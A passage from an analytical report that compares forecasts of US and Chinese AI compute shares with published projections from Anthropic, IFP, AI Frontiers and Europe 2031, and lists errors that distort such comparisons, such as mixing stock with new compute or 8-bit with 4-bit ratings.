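The forecast depends most on legal chip sales to China, and the US and Chinese governments have both changed their rules on these several times. If sales stay near zero, the largest factor becomes how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Evidence on rental is also the weakest for any input, so better information about who uses data centres in South-East Asia would improve the forecast more than another estimate of Huawei's output.

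### How the results compare with published projections

Anthropic doesn't name the study behind its ratio of 11 to one, or give the year, unit or treatment of rented chips. To compare the three cases with this ratio, suppose again that other countries use 10% of the world's compute:

| Case | US to China, world stock of 100M | US to China, world stock of 125M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight controls | 19 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
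| Recent rates | 9 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Large legal sales | 7 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The figure of 11 falls in the middle case, although Anthropic presents it as the result of tighter controls. The study may assume that China keeps some of its smuggled or rented supply. It may also use a smaller world total, since China's existing chips would make up a larger share if the American stock grew more slowly.

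Some of IFP's ratios are much higher. In its analysis of a possible sale of scaled-down Blackwell chips, IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. In a separate analysis of Hopper chips, IFP gives a ratio of 21 if it rates Blackwell chips at 8 bits and 49 if it rates them at 4 bits, so the choice of number format alone more than doubles the ratio.

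These ratios compare the compute added in one year. At the end of 2025, the United States owned about 8 times as much compute in total as China had inside its borders. If the United States then added 25 million H100e in a year and China added 1/31 as much, the ratio of total compute would rise to only about 14.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests allowing enough exports to keep the American advantage at around 8 or 9 to 1, which it describes as a bit below the current level. At 9 to 1, Chinese developers could have 9% of the world's compute if other countries use 10%. Starting from the "recent rates" case, this would leave room for about 2.5 million H200s if the world total is 125 million H100e, but 300,000 if it is 100 million. A government using this rule would need a good estimate of the world total to set a quota.

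*Europe 2031* expects China to have 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031, measured in gigawatts. At the present difference in efficiency, that is about 7% measured in H100e. The forecast counts what China owns, so the comparison should leave out rented chips. Without them, China has 4.9% to 6.1% at the end of 2027 in the "recent rates" case, and its share would need to recover modestly to reach 7% by 2031. That is plausible because *Europe 2031* expects growth in the world stock to slow to 1.25-fold a year, and a given amount of Chinese production adds more to China's share when the total grows slowly.

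### Errors that spoil these comparisons

Several mistakes are large enough to change the conclusion of a comparison:

- Comparing a share of new compute with a share of the stock. China got about 5% of the compute added in 2026 inside its borders but had about 7% of the stock at the end of the year.
- Comparing ownership with use. For the end of 2025, this is the difference between 6% and 14.6%.
- Adding smuggled chips to the customs estimate, which would turn 10% into 13%.
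- Treating Huawei and Nvidia as China and the United States. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped 4.5% as much computing power as Nvidia, but only 2.9% of the total for the five designers in Voronoi's chart.
- Dividing running chips by sold chips. The 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 were 11% of the running total but less than 9% of the chips sold.
- Mixing number formats. Rating Nvidia's 2026 chips by their 4-bit speed and the older stock by 8-bit speed can add 8 million H100e to the world total.
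- Using a share of all computing. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. If this referred to AI chips, China would have about 10 million H100e in 2026, nearly three times the count inside the country.
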